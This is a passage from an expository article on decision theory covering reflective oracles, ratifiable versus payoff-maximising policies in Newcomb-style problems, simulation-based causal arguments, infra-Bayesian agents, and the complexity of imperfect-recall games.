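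*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers this a strong point in favour of using reflective oracles with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that could learn about any computable environment. An agent with such an oracle could be part of the environment it reasons about, and an approximation of the agent could run until time ran out and then act on its latest guess. The paper's main reservation is that the model still assumes unlimited computing power. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that reflective oracles also exist for a predictor that considers every program with access to the oracle. Such a predictor can therefore make predictions about a world that contains it.

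The difficulty comes from requiring the oracle to answer every possible question. Fallenstein and colleagues show that if programs can ask only a fixed, finite list of questions, and only a limited number of times, one can construct an ordinary game whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers. For the program that contradicts the oracle, this game has three players. A method for finding Nash equilibria can then compute the answers, though it can still take a very long time.

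### Choosing a whole policy

An agent who wants a ratifiable policy looks for one that is a best response to itself. She could drop this equilibrium condition and instead compare whole policies by their average payoff, taking into account how her environment responds to each one. Bell and colleagues note that if this payoff changes continuously with the policy, some policy has the highest payoff, because the set of policies is compact.

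The two approaches can give very different results:

| Problem | Ratifiable policy | Policy with the highest average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, as Bell and colleagues set it up | Two boxes, worth 5 | One box, worth 10 |
| Death in Damascus with less harm in Aleppo | Aleppo with probability 2/3, worth 6.67 | The same |
| Death in Damascus with the threshold predictor | None | An even mix, worth −5 |
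| Red and blue boxes, with a predictor who puts the money in the red box for people who randomise | None | None |

The agent has a best policy against the threshold predictor, even though that predictor's response is discontinuous. But if the predictor favours people who randomise, she has none, because her average payoff keeps rising as she makes the red box more likely, then drops when she makes it certain. This is a minor problem in practice. If payoffs are bounded, some policy always comes as close as she likes to the highest possible payoff, whereas no policy is even close to ratifiable against the threshold predictor.

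Causal decision theorists will object to this approach for the same reason they object to one-boxing. Choosing the policy in advance does not always remove this objection. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* points out that if the predictor bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, nothing she plans later can affect the forecast.

The same paper also offers a causal argument for the best policy. If the predictor makes its forecast by simulating the agent, she can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real agent's box. With a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation, the expected payoff of one-boxing is higher by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

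If the predictor is only 75% accurate, she can suppose that it tosses a coin, simulates her if the coin lands tails, and otherwise decides at random whether to fill the box. Philosophers disagree about whether her credence in being the simulation should be 1/4 or 1/3, but one-boxing is better by at least $249,250 in either case.

Other kinds of dependence need more elaborate simulations. In one of the paper's examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each can cooperate with her twin or testify against her. Theodora decides twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability:

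F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This would happen if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times on each occasion, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, and the real one should have a credence of 1/7 that she is real. With the payoffs in the example, Dorothea does best on average by cooperating about 88% of the time, which is worth about 2.19 to her, compared with about 2.08 for always cooperating or always testifying.

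The paper proves that if the dependence is smooth enough to have a slope everywhere, causal decision theory always permits the best policy, given suitable beliefs about being a simulation. If the dependence is continuous but not smooth, a series of simulation models can still approximate it. In some discontinuous cases, no reasonable assignment of such beliefs works. Even in the smooth cases, causal decision theory may also permit worse policies.

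Some programs choose whole policies directly. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built one for *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). It uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents that may be unable to assign probabilities to some possibilities. The program has a finite list of policies. For each one, it calculates the lowest expected payoff across the environments it allows for, then it uses the policy for which this payoff is highest.

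The program was tested on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the opaque box contains either $10 or nothing and the other box contains $1. A predictor with accuracy a fills the opaque box with probability p(2a − 1) + (1 − a), where p is the probability that the policy takes one box. One-boxing has the higher average payoff when a is above 0.55, and the program switched to one-boxing at that accuracy. When a is 0.9, always taking one box pays an average of $9, and always taking two pays an average of $2.

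This tests calculation more than learning, because the program knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start. With nothing unknown, the worst case is the only case, so the result does not depend on the infra-Bayesian part of the design. Aryal and colleagues write that the program also behaves optimally in both versions of Death in Damascus and in a game like the Nice Demon problem, but they report no figures for these.

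A finite list of policies always contains a best one, even if payoffs are discontinuous, but which policy is best can depend on the list. With the predictor who favours people who randomise, a list in steps of 0.01 gives a setting of 0.99, and a finer list gives a setting closer to 1.

Planning for the worst case in an unknown environment can worsen results when disasters are rare. Aryal and colleagues also tested programs on a choice between two actions, the better of which sometimes hid a disastrous trap. When traps were rare, the median shortfall from the best possible result was 39.6 for their worst-case planner and 0.4 for a standard program built on the correct assumption that traps were rare. When traps were common, the median shortfall was 9.6 for their planner and about 610 for a standard program built on the wrong assumption that traps were rare.

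### How hard the calculations are

Finding the policy with the highest average payoff can take far more computation than finding an equilibrium. Most computer science results on this come from games of imperfect recall, in which a player forgets things she once knew. A player who can't tell her decisions apart has to use the same policy for all of them, much as an agent shares a policy with a simulation of herself.

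In one such game, a driver passes three junctions that look the same to him, and he can't remember how many he has passed. He gets home, which is worth 6, only if he continues at the first two and exits at the third. If he continues with probability c each time, his average payoff is 6c²(1 − c), which is highest, at about 0.89, when c is 2/3.

Always exiting is worth nothing, but it is an equilibrium by causal reasoning. If the driver continued at one junction and exited at the next as usual, he still wouldn't get home, so he has no reason to change just one decision. By evidential reasoning, changing his policy now means changing it at every junction, so always exiting is not an equilibrium.

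*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) proves that the causal equilibria of these games are exactly the policies from which no small change improves the payoff to first order. For the driver who always exits, the payoff curve starts out flat, so a program that improves its policy by following the slope would not move. The best policy is always both an evidential and a causal equilibrium, so the difficulty is that there may also be worse equilibria.

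They also prove that deciding whether any policy reaches a given payoff is NP-hard, even in games where all the player's decisions look the same to her. No algorithm can therefore do it quickly in every case unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

A causal equilibrium is easier to find. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that an efficient algorithm can find one to moderate precision in single-player games. Finding one accurate to many decimal places belongs to a class of search problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. In some games every equilibrium uses irrational probabilities, so an exact answer cannot be written as fractions.

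With several players, a causal equilibrium still always exists, but a Nash equilibrium may not. In an example from the 2024 paper, a footballer chooses left or right twice before a penalty kick and forgets her first choice before making the second. She can score only if the choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could favour a side. But if she picks each side with equal probability, her choices fail to match half the time, and she would do better to choose left both times, so no Nash equilibrium exists. Under causal reasoning, she can change only one choice at a time, which gains her nothing, so picking each side with equal probability is an equilibrium.

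Tewolde and colleagues show that finding a causal equilibrium in these games is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game. Their proof uses the Nash map from Skyrms's model of deliberation, with k = 1. Applying the map repeatedly may never reach a fixed point, but other algorithms can find one by following a path through the set of policies. Deciding whether a Nash or an evidential equilibrium exists is harder.

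Finding the ratifiable mix that Halpern's theorem guarantees is as hard in general as finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. The ratifiable mix is an equilibrium of a game in which two players have the same options and payoffs and use the same mix, and David Gale, Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker showed in 1950 how to turn any two-player game into a game of this kind. No known algorithm finds these equilibria efficiently in every case, though problems with only a few options are easy to solve.

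Tewolde and colleagues ask whether causal reasoning might therefore suit agents with limited computing power. The driver who always exits is a reason for caution, because an equilibrium that is easy to find can be worthless. It is also unclear which practical methods work best. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) discusses regret matching, a method that favours actions in proportion to how much better they would have done in the past, and notes that the performance of different algorithms is poorly understood even for a closely related class of games with several players.
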